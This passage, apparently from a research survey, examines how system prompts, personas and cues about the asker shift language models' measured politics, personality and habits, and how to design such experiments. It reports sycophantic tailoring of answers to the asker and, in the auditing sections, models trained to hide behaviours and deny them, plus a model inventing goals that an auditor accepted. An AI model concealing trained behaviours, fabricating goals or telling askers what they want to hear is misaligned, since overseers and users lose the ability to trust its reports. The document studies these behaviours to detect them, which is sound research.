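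Kishore's simulated data show the same pattern. Reruns of a single configuration had a reliability of about 0.93, but this fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84. Kishore recommends using six to ten carefully checked paraphrases to estimate how much wording matters. In real data on safety and ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been because they ignored such variation.

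### Two models under three prompts

In a hypothetical example, a researcher measures how often two models open with praise, testing each with no system prompt, with a company's default prompt and with a corporate customer's prompt.

| Replies that open with praise (invented) | No prompt | Default prompt | Corporate prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
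| Mean | 65% | 56% | 44% | 55% |

Without a system prompt, Model B praises more. Under either of the other prompts, Model A does. The standard way to describe such data is

$$y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}.$$

$y_{mpr}$ is the result of run $r$ for model $m$ under prompt $p$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean, 55. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is +5 for A and −5 for B. The prompt effect $\beta_p$ is +10, +1 and −11 for the three prompts. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the effect of a particular pair of model and prompt that the first three terms don't predict, and $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ is chance variation.

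To see how much each term matters, square its values and add them up over all six cells:

- The model effect contributes $3 \times (5^2 + 5^2) = 150$.
- The prompt effect contributes $2 \times (10^2 + 1^2 + 11^2) = 444$.
- The interaction contributes $2 \times (10^2 + 1^2 + 9^2) = 364$.

The total is 958, so the model accounts for 16% of the variation, the prompt for 46% and the interaction for 38%.

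Because of the interaction, a single score can't adequately describe each model. Without the interaction term, the equation predicts 70% for Model A and 60% for Model B when there is no system prompt, but the actual figures are 60% and 70%. Model A's lead over Model B is −10, 12 or 28 points depending on the prompt, so the average lead of 10 points doesn't describe any of the three conditions. That average also depends on weighting the prompts equally. If 80% of real conversations had no system prompt and the other two prompts had 10% each, Model B would score higher on average, at 64% to Model A's 60%.

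The percentages of variation depend on which prompts the researcher includes. If the researcher drops the corporate prompt, the model's share falls from 16% to less than 1%, although neither model has changed. The percentages also depend on the behavior being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% in how many ideas they contained.

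The example treats each percentage as exact. With 100 replies per cell, the 10-point gap in the first column would have a standard error of almost 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 replies, the standard error would be about 2 points. Without repeated runs, chance differences get mixed in with the interaction or the prompt effect.

Researchers sometimes deliberately leave out the interaction between model and system prompt. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) estimates the average effect of a system prompt across two models, and finds that a persona with explicit directions added about 84 tokens to each reply. This average is legitimate, but it could hide the fact that one model added 160 tokens and the other almost none.

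Model rankings sometimes reverse in practice, at least when the wording of a grader's prompt changes. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between differently worded prompts on one question-answering task.

### Two studies of the Political Compass Test

Experiments of this kind have often used the Political Compass Test. People taking it rate how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements, and their answers produce an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Two studies used the test to examine how stable a model's scores are. They mostly varied the text around the questions rather than a hidden system prompt, so their methods are more useful here than the size of the effects they found.

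Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, changed both the prompt and the weights. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models separately on each of eight datasets, four with political text and four without. That gave nine versions of each model, including the original. They tested each version with ten prompts and eight combinations of sampling settings. They planned 2,880 completed tests but got 2,693 because some fine-tuned models left some questions unanswered.

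They then ran a two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of prompt, fine-tuning and their interaction, as in the invented example. Prompt wording had a significant effect on both scores in all four models, and fine-tuning had a significant effect on every score except Falcon's economic score. Kamal and colleagues describe the interaction as significant too, but in their detailed results it passed the usual 5% threshold for both scores in Gemma and Mistral and for neither in Llama and Falcon. The effect of fine-tuning on Gemma and Mistral therefore depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

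The sampling settings made little difference, but fine-tuning on text without political content shifted the social score in at least three of four tasks for every model, just as fine-tuning on political text did. A shift in a trained model's score therefore doesn't show that the training taught it a political view.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied many more features of the test: the language, introduction, instruction, answer format, option order and persona wording. They used eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at three levels of numerical precision. Testing every combination would have required 134,400 versions for each model and persona, before counting the statements. They drew 300 with Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each option of each feature appear about equally often. For every version, they recorded the probabilities of the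 four possible answers to all 62 statements, rather than sampling one answer.

That let them split the variance of a score $C$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

In this formula, $s$ is one version of the test. The first part is the model's uncertainty when the version stays the same, and the second is how much the expected score varies between versions. Language was among the largest influences, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

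Lowering the temperature made the models' answers more repeatable, but in the four largest models the total variance stayed roughly flat because the answers became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A researcher who always takes the most probable answer could therefore get identical results from every rerun and wrongly conclude that the score is stable. This is compatible with Kamal and colleagues' result, because they tested whether sampling settings changed the average score.

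Debevc and colleagues also found that stability can mean very little. Gemma 3 1B stayed near the center of the compass whatever persona it had, but its answers pointed in the expected direction 50% of the time, as random answers would. The model was barely responding to the statements, so it wasn't holding a centrist position. Option order could have hidden this, because a model that always picks the first option scores +4.36 on the social axis in the standard order, a strongly authoritarian result. The researchers removed this bias by averaging over four arrangements of the options.

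The researchers analyzed each model separately, so their results show how sensitive each model was but don't estimate an interaction between model and prompt. They also caution that 300 versions cannot reveal every interaction among the features of the test.

### Finding the line responsible

If a prompt does change the behavior, a prompt ablation can help to show which part of it is responsible. But deleting a line also makes the prompt shorter, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this changes two things at once. A better test includes several versions. Suppose the corporate prompt contains the line "Be direct about problems":

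| Version of the corporate prompt | Model B's replies that open with praise (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 30% |
| Line deleted | 62% |
| Line replaced with equally long text about office hours | 61% |
| Line reworded as "State any faults plainly" | 32% |

The sentence about office hours controls for length, and the reworded line controls for word choice. The results suggest that the line's meaning lowers the rate of praise. If the office-hours version had scored 33%, length would have been a better explanation, and if the reworded version had scored 60%, the effect would have depended on particular words.

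*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used filler text as a control. Llama-3.1-8B's median reply was 483 characters with no added instruction, 517 with filler text and 26 with an instruction to be concise, so the extra words alone evidently did not shorten the replies.

Ablating one sentence can miss a real cause when other sentences in the prompt repeat the same information. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested ablation on long descriptions of people's behavior. In 16 cases, the researchers replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant with neutral filler of the same length in one version and with its opposite in another. They found no clear effect from changing single sentences, probably because other sentences described the same behavior. Deleting all the related sentences together would be a fairer test.

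Some lines in a system prompt may also affect behavior only when they appear together. A full test of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts would therefore need eight versions of the prompt, one for each combination of the lines, including the version with none of them.

### Measuring how firmly a model holds a habit

Deleting lines shows what the prompt contributes. To find out how strong the model's own tendency is, a researcher can add instructions against it and make them gradually stronger. In this invented example, two models open with praise equally often when nothing discourages it:

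| Instruction in the system prompt | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| None about praise | 70% | 70% |
| "You need not open with a compliment." | 25% | 68% |
| "Do not open with a compliment." | 3% | 45% |
| The same, with a reason and three examples | 0% | 20% |

Model D's habit seems stronger, but the model might instead be bad at following system prompts, as Llama-3.1-8B was in the tests of conflicting instructions described earlier. To check, the researcher should also give both models equally strong instructions about something unrelated, such as ending each reply with a question. If Model D follows those as well as Model C does, the difference in the table is probably specific to praise.

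Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, used the number of instructions as a measure of strength. Their system prompts listed $k$ principles for or against a trait, such as keeping things organized and clean. The model then answered yes or no when asked whether it would make various statements. For steering away from a trait, their index is

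$$\gamma_k^- = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^-) - W(p_k, \hat{p}^-)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)}.$$

$W$ is a distance between probability distributions, $p$ describes the model's answers without steering, and $p_k$ describes them with $k$ principles. $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ would be the results if every answer favored or opposed the trait, respectively. An index of 0 means the principles had no effect. If a habit fell from 70% to 40%, the index would be roughly 0.3, out of a possible 0.7.

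Many of the models had a skewed baseline and were easier to steer in one direction than the other. A single test of resistance can therefore mislead, so it helps to try both strengthening and weakening the habit.

Obeying a counter-instruction doesn't show that a habit was never trained. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, provide a case in which the cause is known. They trained versions of four open-weight models to prefer either logic ("thinking") or personal values ("feeling"), then gave them prompts that matched or opposed the training. In one task, the model chose between machines after seeing some of their past rewards. The figures are the share of choices that went to the machine with fewer observations:

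| Llama 3.2 3B | No personality prompt | "Thinking" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained toward "feeling" | 31.3% | 66.3% |

Training lowered the rate by 43 points, and the opposing prompt closed most of that gap. The remaining effect of training was 12.3 points, measured by comparing the two models under the same prompt. Comparing the trained model's 66.3% with the prompt to the original model's 74.3% without it would understate the effect, because the prompt also raised the original model's rate. The trained tendency persisted under opposing instructions, as Liu and colleagues emphasize, but it became much weaker, and they also show a case in which it reversed.

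A model can also respond to a counter-instruction in a way that the score misses. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes models that rated a task as less aversive after using a tool whose description suggested relief. When instructed to treat such language as cosmetic, Gemini and Grok still rated the task as less aversive after using the tool, but Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it altogether, a change that ratings taken after tool use would not show.

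### Testing the method on known quirks

Researchers can test these methods on models in which they planted the behavior themselves. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this with system prompts to test Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates and scores test conversations. They wrote ten prompts that each gave a Claude model a different quirk, then ran 50 conversations with each quirky version and 50 with the same model without the prompt. They hid the system prompt from both the model that conducted the conversations and the one that scored them.

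Bloom distinguished the prompted model from the unprompted one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unprompted model showed about as often as the prompted one. A tester who had seen only the prompted model could easily have attributed the habit to the prompt.

The method's success also depended on which AI model conducted the conversations. For a quirk that made the tested model increasingly peppy, the measured difference was about 6 points on a 10-point scale with one interviewer and 1 point with GPT-5.

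*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the behavior comes from training. The researchers released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess it. An automated investigator could write system prompts and hold conversations with a model, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% when the investigator had a tool that generated many varied text openings for the model to continue.

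The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the text-opening tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that described the behavior. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its benefit mostly disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Results from one kind of planted quirk may therefore not apply to another, let alone to habits that arise by accident in commercial training.

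Even in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used a system prompt, which told each model that it was PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, without mentioning the trained behavior. They observed the behavior under that identity, and it might be weaker under another.

An investigator also needs to examine models with no hidden quirk, because a system prompt can create evidence of a disposition that nobody trained. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined an ordinary Llama 70B under different system prompts. With two of the prompts, it correctly concluded about half the time that the model had no hidden quirk. With one that forbade the model to deny having goals, it did so only 8% of the time. The model often made up a goal, such as maximizing user engagement, and the auditor accepted it as real.

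Neither Bloom's experiment nor AuditBench tests whether an investigator can tell a prompted quirk from a trained one. A direct test would use four versions of a model: one with no quirk, one with a prompted quirk, one with the same quirk trained in, and one with the quirk both prompted and trained in. The investigator could add or change instructions but not see the original prompt. Liu and colleagues' experiment used much of this design, but they already knew which version was which. Another possible starting point is a Llama 3.3 70B model with a hidden objective, which Anthropic has released along with its training data.

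A response's style is only a weak sign that a disposition was trained. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen-2.5 model told to act paranoid kept adding notes that it was an AI and did not really feel paranoia, while versions trained to be paranoid added no such notes. But a better prompt could forbid the notes, and different training could teach them.

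### What open weights add

When a model's weights are downloadable, a researcher can be sure that the checkpoint hasn't changed between conditions, retrain the model, as Kamal and colleagues did, or read its answer probabilities directly. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes a way to numerically increase or decrease a system prompt's influence during text generation, so researchers don't have to keep writing stronger prompts.

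Open weights also make it possible to compare a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measures the change between prompts $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^A \rVert_F^2},$$

where $X^A$ and $X^B$ hold the activations under each prompt. The measure is zero if nothing changes. The largest changes came from pairs that included an irrelevant prompt, so a large internal change doesn't by itself show that an instruction matters to the behavior under study.

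The comparison is more informative when the control text is about as long as the text being tested. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder not to see false correlations with an unrelated reminder of similar length. Both changed internal features linked to structure and instructions, but only the relevant reminder strongly increased features linked to analysis and causal reasoning. This suggests that the model responded to the reminder's meaning, although the feature changes may not have caused its behavior.

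Access to a model's activations does not guarantee that an auditor will find a disposition. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models, but the three best tools overall worked only with text.

### Prompts outside the sample

Even a large, careful sample of prompts can miss a trained disposition. If a behavior never appears under 60 randomly drawn prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the prompts in the range sampled would trigger it. In a product with a million different customer prompts, 5% is still 50,000. This calculation assumes that a triggering prompt would reliably produce the behavior, and it doesn't cover prompts outside the range sampled.

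Some triggers would be very hard to guess. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models whose training had linked a preference about animals to an unrelated one about trees. A system prompt that told the model to love owls also brought out the trained answer to questions about its favorite tree, though the prompt never mentioned trees. This happened with all three wordings tested, and never in models without the training. Someone testing ordinary system prompts, such as those for banks or cooking apps, would have no reason to mention owls.

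In the insecure-code experiments described earlier, Dubiński and colleagues used a coding-style format to trigger misaligned answers even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. A researcher who suspects something similar can add prompts that resemble the likely training data, but outsiders rarely know what that data was. Even in AuditBench, where the investigator knew each model had a planted behavior, the best tool failed in 42% of runs.

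## How much do system prompts shift measured values, personality and politics?

A system prompt that tells a model to answer as a committed ideologue can move its score across most of a political scale. A politically neutral prompt of the same length hardly changed the score in the one model where researchers tried it. Hints about who is asking can also have large effects, depending on the hint and the topic.

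Researchers often describe all of these as effects of "the prompt" or "the persona", but they involve different changes:

| What changes | Invented example | What a shift in political answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | "You are a retired general who values order above all." | The model can play the character |
| Ordinary deployment prompt | "You are a bank's support assistant. Keep answers short." | Instructions about the product affect unrelated opinions |
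| Cue about the asker | "The user is a retired general." | The model adapts to its audience |

A model told to answer as a general is following instructions when its score changes, so the change is weak evidence of how stable the original score was. A shift under the bank's prompt would be more surprising, because nobody asked for it.

### Persona prompts

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, with 12 political personas, each described in the system prompt in 70 to 250 words. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. Each model rated 70 political statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", ten times under each persona and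 ten times without one. This produced 63,700 answers across the seven models.

The persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% of that in scores for progressive or traditional social views. Differences between models explained less than 3% of either. The interaction between persona and model explained another 8% and 5%, so the models differed more in how they responded to personas than in their average positions.

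Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, sums up this result as "the persona, not the model, determines the answer". That is a fair summary of the experiment, but the percentages depend heavily on its design. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because they chose personas to span the political range. They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test. In that audit, the model explained more than 90% of the variance. The two results are compatible if switching models changes the answers more than rewording the test does, but much less than switching political personas does.

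All seven models moved in the requested directions, although a model trained to resist political steering could have kept the same score throughout or refused to answer. When the researchers explicitly allowed DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to refuse, it refused to answer only 5 of 420 questions.

Some of this movement was from "neutral" to an opinion, rather than from one opinion to its opposite. Without a persona, the models chose "neutral" for 38% of answers on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Under the strongest left-wing economic persona, the average fell to 2%. The test also required a single label for each statement, which can make a mixed view look like a clear one.

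#### Are models easier to push to the right?

The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the seven models an average of 52 points on scales from 0 to 100, while its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Six of the models started on the economic left, and all seven started on the progressive side of the social scale. The difference may reflect these starting positions rather than greater compliance with right-wing instructions.

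How far a persona moves a model depends partly on where the model starts, so distance moved is not enough to compare compliance with different personas. Suppose a model starts at 70 on an economic scale from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). If a left-wing persona takes it to 90 and a right-wing persona takes it to 10, both leave it 10 points from their target, but the left-wing persona has moved it 20 points and the right-wing persona 60. In the experiment, the left-wing persona brought the models slightly closer to its target, leaving them 8 points away on average compared with 11 for the right-wing persona.

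#### Limits to steering

Personas gave the researchers only partial control over the models' political scores. Five of the seven models scored less far left on economics under the strongest left-wing persona than under the middle-strength one. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on government authority, such as left-wing and authoritarian. They plotted each model's average position under the four combinations and measured the area enclosed by those points. The area covered 39% of the possible space for Qwen3.6 Max Preview but only 13% to 15% for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini.

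These personas contained nothing about progressive or traditional social views, but the models' scores on that scale still varied by 32 to 62 points. The models seem to have learned that certain opinions go together, so asking for one also produces others. Some of the variation could also come from the questionnaire, because one statement can count toward several scales.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of personas on seven open-weight models. The study used 200,000 short synthetic descriptions of people, such as a historian of Turkish journalism or a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had each model complete the 62-statement Political Compass Test as each person. Most results fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The larger models covered more of the compass than the smaller ones, with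 Llama-3.1-70B reaching 49% of it and Qwen2.5-7B 14%.

The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table gives the average shift for four of the models on scales from −10 to +10, where positive numbers mean more right-wing or more authoritarian.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic / social | "Left-libertarian": economic / social |
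|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 / +3.71 | −0.74 / −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 / +7.18 | −1.02 / −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 / +1.36 | +2.83 / −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 / +6.88 | −1.77 / −2.35 |

For Qwen2.5-72B, the social shift under the right-authoritarian label was 5.7 times the typical spread between personas, which is very large by social science standards. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects on most models, which started closer to that position. It also moved Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models to the right on economics. The right-authoritarian label, however, moved all seven models in the intended direction.

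Even without an added label, personas connected with history tended to score further left than a model's average, and those connected with business further right. Some of the original persona descriptions contained political words, so the profession alone may not explain the difference. Still, a developer who gives an assistant the character of a business expert could shift its political answers without meaning to.

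### Ordinary deployment prompts

The best evidence on a bland prompt comes from a control in the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, a 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer" that had no political content and was about as long as the strongest political personas. It moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 3.9 points, while the four strongest political personas moved it by 38 on average. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the persona effects. But this was one neutral text on one model, and a reflective character is quite different from a bank's instructions to its support assistant.

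Political instructions in deployed system prompts can have political effects, as The New York Times found with xAI's prompts for Grok. But its test doesn't show what the rest of each prompt did.

Consumer apps offer indirect evidence, because each company adds its own default prompt. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026: Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. They scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5.

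All five configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons. Any differences between the companies' prompts weren't enough to change the overall pattern. The prompts could still have pushed every chatbot in a similar direction, and three of the five configurations came from Anthropic.

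Vasilyev also found three changes that altered the scores with little or no visible sign in the apps. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Anthropic might have changed the prompt or sent the questions to a different checkpoint, but a user could not have told which, even with a month of daily records.

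None of these studies gave the same models a questionnaire under a broad sample of ordinary prompts, such as those used by banks, schools and cooking apps. Without that comparison, the small effect of "The Reflective Inquirer" is encouraging but doesn't show that ordinary prompts generally don't shift political scores.

### Cues about who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that a political test hints at who is asking, even when nobody states it. A list of multiple-choice policy questions looks like something a researcher wrote, and a model may adjust its answers to suit a researcher.

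In April 2026, researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API service, with no system prompt. Their "default prompt" was therefore the question alone, not a company's default system prompt. They used a 25-item political quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, and the Political Compass Test.

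For the survey questions, they compared each model's answer with those of Democrats and Republicans. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far, to match another. For a question with $K$ ordered options,

$$W(p, q) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lvert F_p(k) - F_q(k) \rvert,$$

where $F_p(k)$ is the share of answers in $p$ that fall on option $k$ or an earlier one. Suppose a model picks the first of two options, which 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans also chose. Its distance is 0.30 from Democrats and 0.65 from Republicans, so the item counts as closer to Democrats.

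With the bare question, all six models were closer to Democrats on most items. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the share was 70% to 77%. The researchers then put one sentence before each of these questions in the user's message and left the rest unchanged:

| Sentence before the question | Items on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure with no sentence |
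| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

The Republican sentence lowered the share of items on which the model was closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, while the Democratic sentence raised it by only 10 to 17. Measured by average distance, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. Part of this gap comes from the starting position, as in the persona experiment, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the items has little room to move further.

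#### What the 75% measures

Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan survey items and asked each model which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" before it gave its own. With no information about the asker, the models named the option most typical of Democrats as the answer the asker wanted 75% of the time on average, and the option most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker had identified as a progressive Democrat and 19% of the time when the asker had identified as a conservative Republican.

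The 75% thus reflects the models' stated guesses about what the asker wants, not how often their own answers matched Democrats' or how often they took the asker to be a Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that models lean left in ordinary audits partly because they adjust to an imagined questioner who expects left-leaning answers. They don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could define one.

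The inference is plausible, but the same figure has another explanation. A model trained to treat the Democratic answer as correct might predict that the asker wants that answer because it predicts that the asker wants the correct one. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. They rated this person's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If the models rated the asker as a centrist but still predicted that this person wanted Democratic answers, the prediction may have come from the models' own defaults.

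Törnberg and Schimmel also considered whether models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They argue against this partly because the models that started furthest left also moved the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They reason that a model with firm views should have resisted. But if all six models had followed an instruction to answer like a Republican and ended up in the same place, those that started furthest left would also have moved the most. With only six models, the correlation can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers accept that instruction-following probably contributed.

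A useful control would apply the same label to someone other than the user, for example by saying that the previous respondent was a conservative Republican. If the answers shifted just as much, the models would be reacting to the label rather than to their audience.

A smaller experiment with nonpartisan askers suggests a fairly steady default. On the same 30 items, describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the asker was described as a conservative Republican.

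#### Cues in a longer conversation

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 study, researchers implied a political affiliation without stating it by giving ChatGPT stereotypically Republican or Democratic statements on diversity programs, abortion, gun rights and vaccination. ChatGPT's later answers tended to follow the politics those statements implied.

Timoneda studied such cues on a larger scale, in a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their views on a topic over several messages, asked the model for its position, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda calls them deployed assistants but reached them through APIs or ran them locally, so the experiment did not include the consumer apps' default prompts.

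On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average was 6.8 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, so it moved by similar amounts in both directions. This fits the idea that the eightfold difference in the inferred-auditor study arose partly because those models had little room to move left, although the models, topics and scales were different.

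The other five models declined to give a view in 76% to 100% of their answers on abortion. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of those to everyone else. An average that scored each refusal as a 5 would make Claude look neutral and hide this difference. Anthropic's app prompt lets Claude decline to share political opinions, but that prompt doesn't apply to the API, so it can't explain Claude's reticence, and training is the more likely source.

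The models were much steadier on some other topics. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change almost as strongly to skeptics as to believers, with averages less than 0.2 points apart on a 10-point scale. Grok moved toward the skeptics' view, and Gemma often declined to answer them. All six models condemned Nazism even when the user had expressed sympathy for it, but they also tended to agree with the user about pineapple on pizza.

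### The same cue in the system prompt

In these experiments the user supplied the cue. A company can also put information about the user in the system prompt, for example from a saved profile. *Position is Power*, by Neumann and colleagues, compared putting such information in the system prompt with putting it in the user's message, using 50 demographic groups and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

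In one part, each model wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for an audience from each group. Software then scored the negative sentiment in each text. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to audience $i$, the bias for that group is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}.$$

A high value means that the tone of the description depends heavily on who is reading. The researchers averaged $B_j$ over the groups and subtracted the result for the user message from the result for the system prompt:

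| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

For five of the six models, the tone varied more when the audience's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in a user message. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user identified as a socialist in a message instead, it described centrists as people who take ideas from left and right.

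The two conditions differed in wording as well as position. In the system condition, the prompt identified the user and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the user condition, the message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist", and the system prompt called the model a helpful assistant. The added instruction comes close to asking the model to adopt a persona, and some models did begin to write as members of the group. It could account for much of the difference in results.

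In the second part of the experiment, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The model also switched to an imitation of Black American speech when the identification was in the system prompt.

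For most models, putting identity information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline than putting it in the user's message did. The extra instruction affects this comparison too, so this design can't show how much of the effect is due to position. Position could still matter, since the tests of conflicting instructions showed that some models give much more weight to the system prompt. A cleaner experiment would use the same two sentences in both positions, then repeat the test with only the identity statement.

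### Personality

Personality inventories usually ask people how well statements such as "I keep my things tidy" describe them. When a system prompt tells a model to play a messy person, its answers describe that character. Such a test can show that the prompt worked, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves without the prompt.

Using statements of this kind, Miehling and colleagues found that models were unevenly steerable, which suggests that the models already had leanings before they were prompted. But their test measured which statements a model would endorse, and a model that endorses tidiness won't necessarily produce tidy work.

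Liu and colleagues' experiment with "thinking" and "feeling" models is more informative because it also measured choices in a task. There, an opposing prompt hid most of a tendency that the researchers had trained into the models, without removing it. A personality score from a single prompt could therefore be a very poor measure of the strength of the underlying tendency.

A model's tendency to agree with statements can also look like a trait on an inventory. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 statements in the Political Compass Test as right-wing and only 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with everything would score slightly to the right. The models they tested still scored left, which makes their left lean more credible. Personality inventories have the same weakness when most statements about a trait are worded in the same direction, and a prompt that makes a model more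 likely to agree could raise several scores at once.

### Unstable values or stable defaults?

Some researchers conclude from shifting scores that models have no stable values to measure, while others think models have stable defaults that instructions can override. The persona experiments can't show which view is right, because a model could play an authoritarian when told to whether or not it had stable defaults. The more useful evidence comes from changes that shouldn't affect the answers, such as rewording a question or mentioning that the asker is retired.

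Rewording a prompt often shifts a small model's measured politics at least as much as an explicit political instruction does. In experiments by Bernardelle and colleagues, rewording moved Mistral-7B's average position on the political compass by about 1.6 points, while adding the label "left-libertarian" moved it by about 1.4. For Llama-3.1-70B, rewording moved the average by 0.7 points and the right-authoritarian label moved it by more than 8. Mistral's score may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's values, while Llama's average is more stable across wordings.

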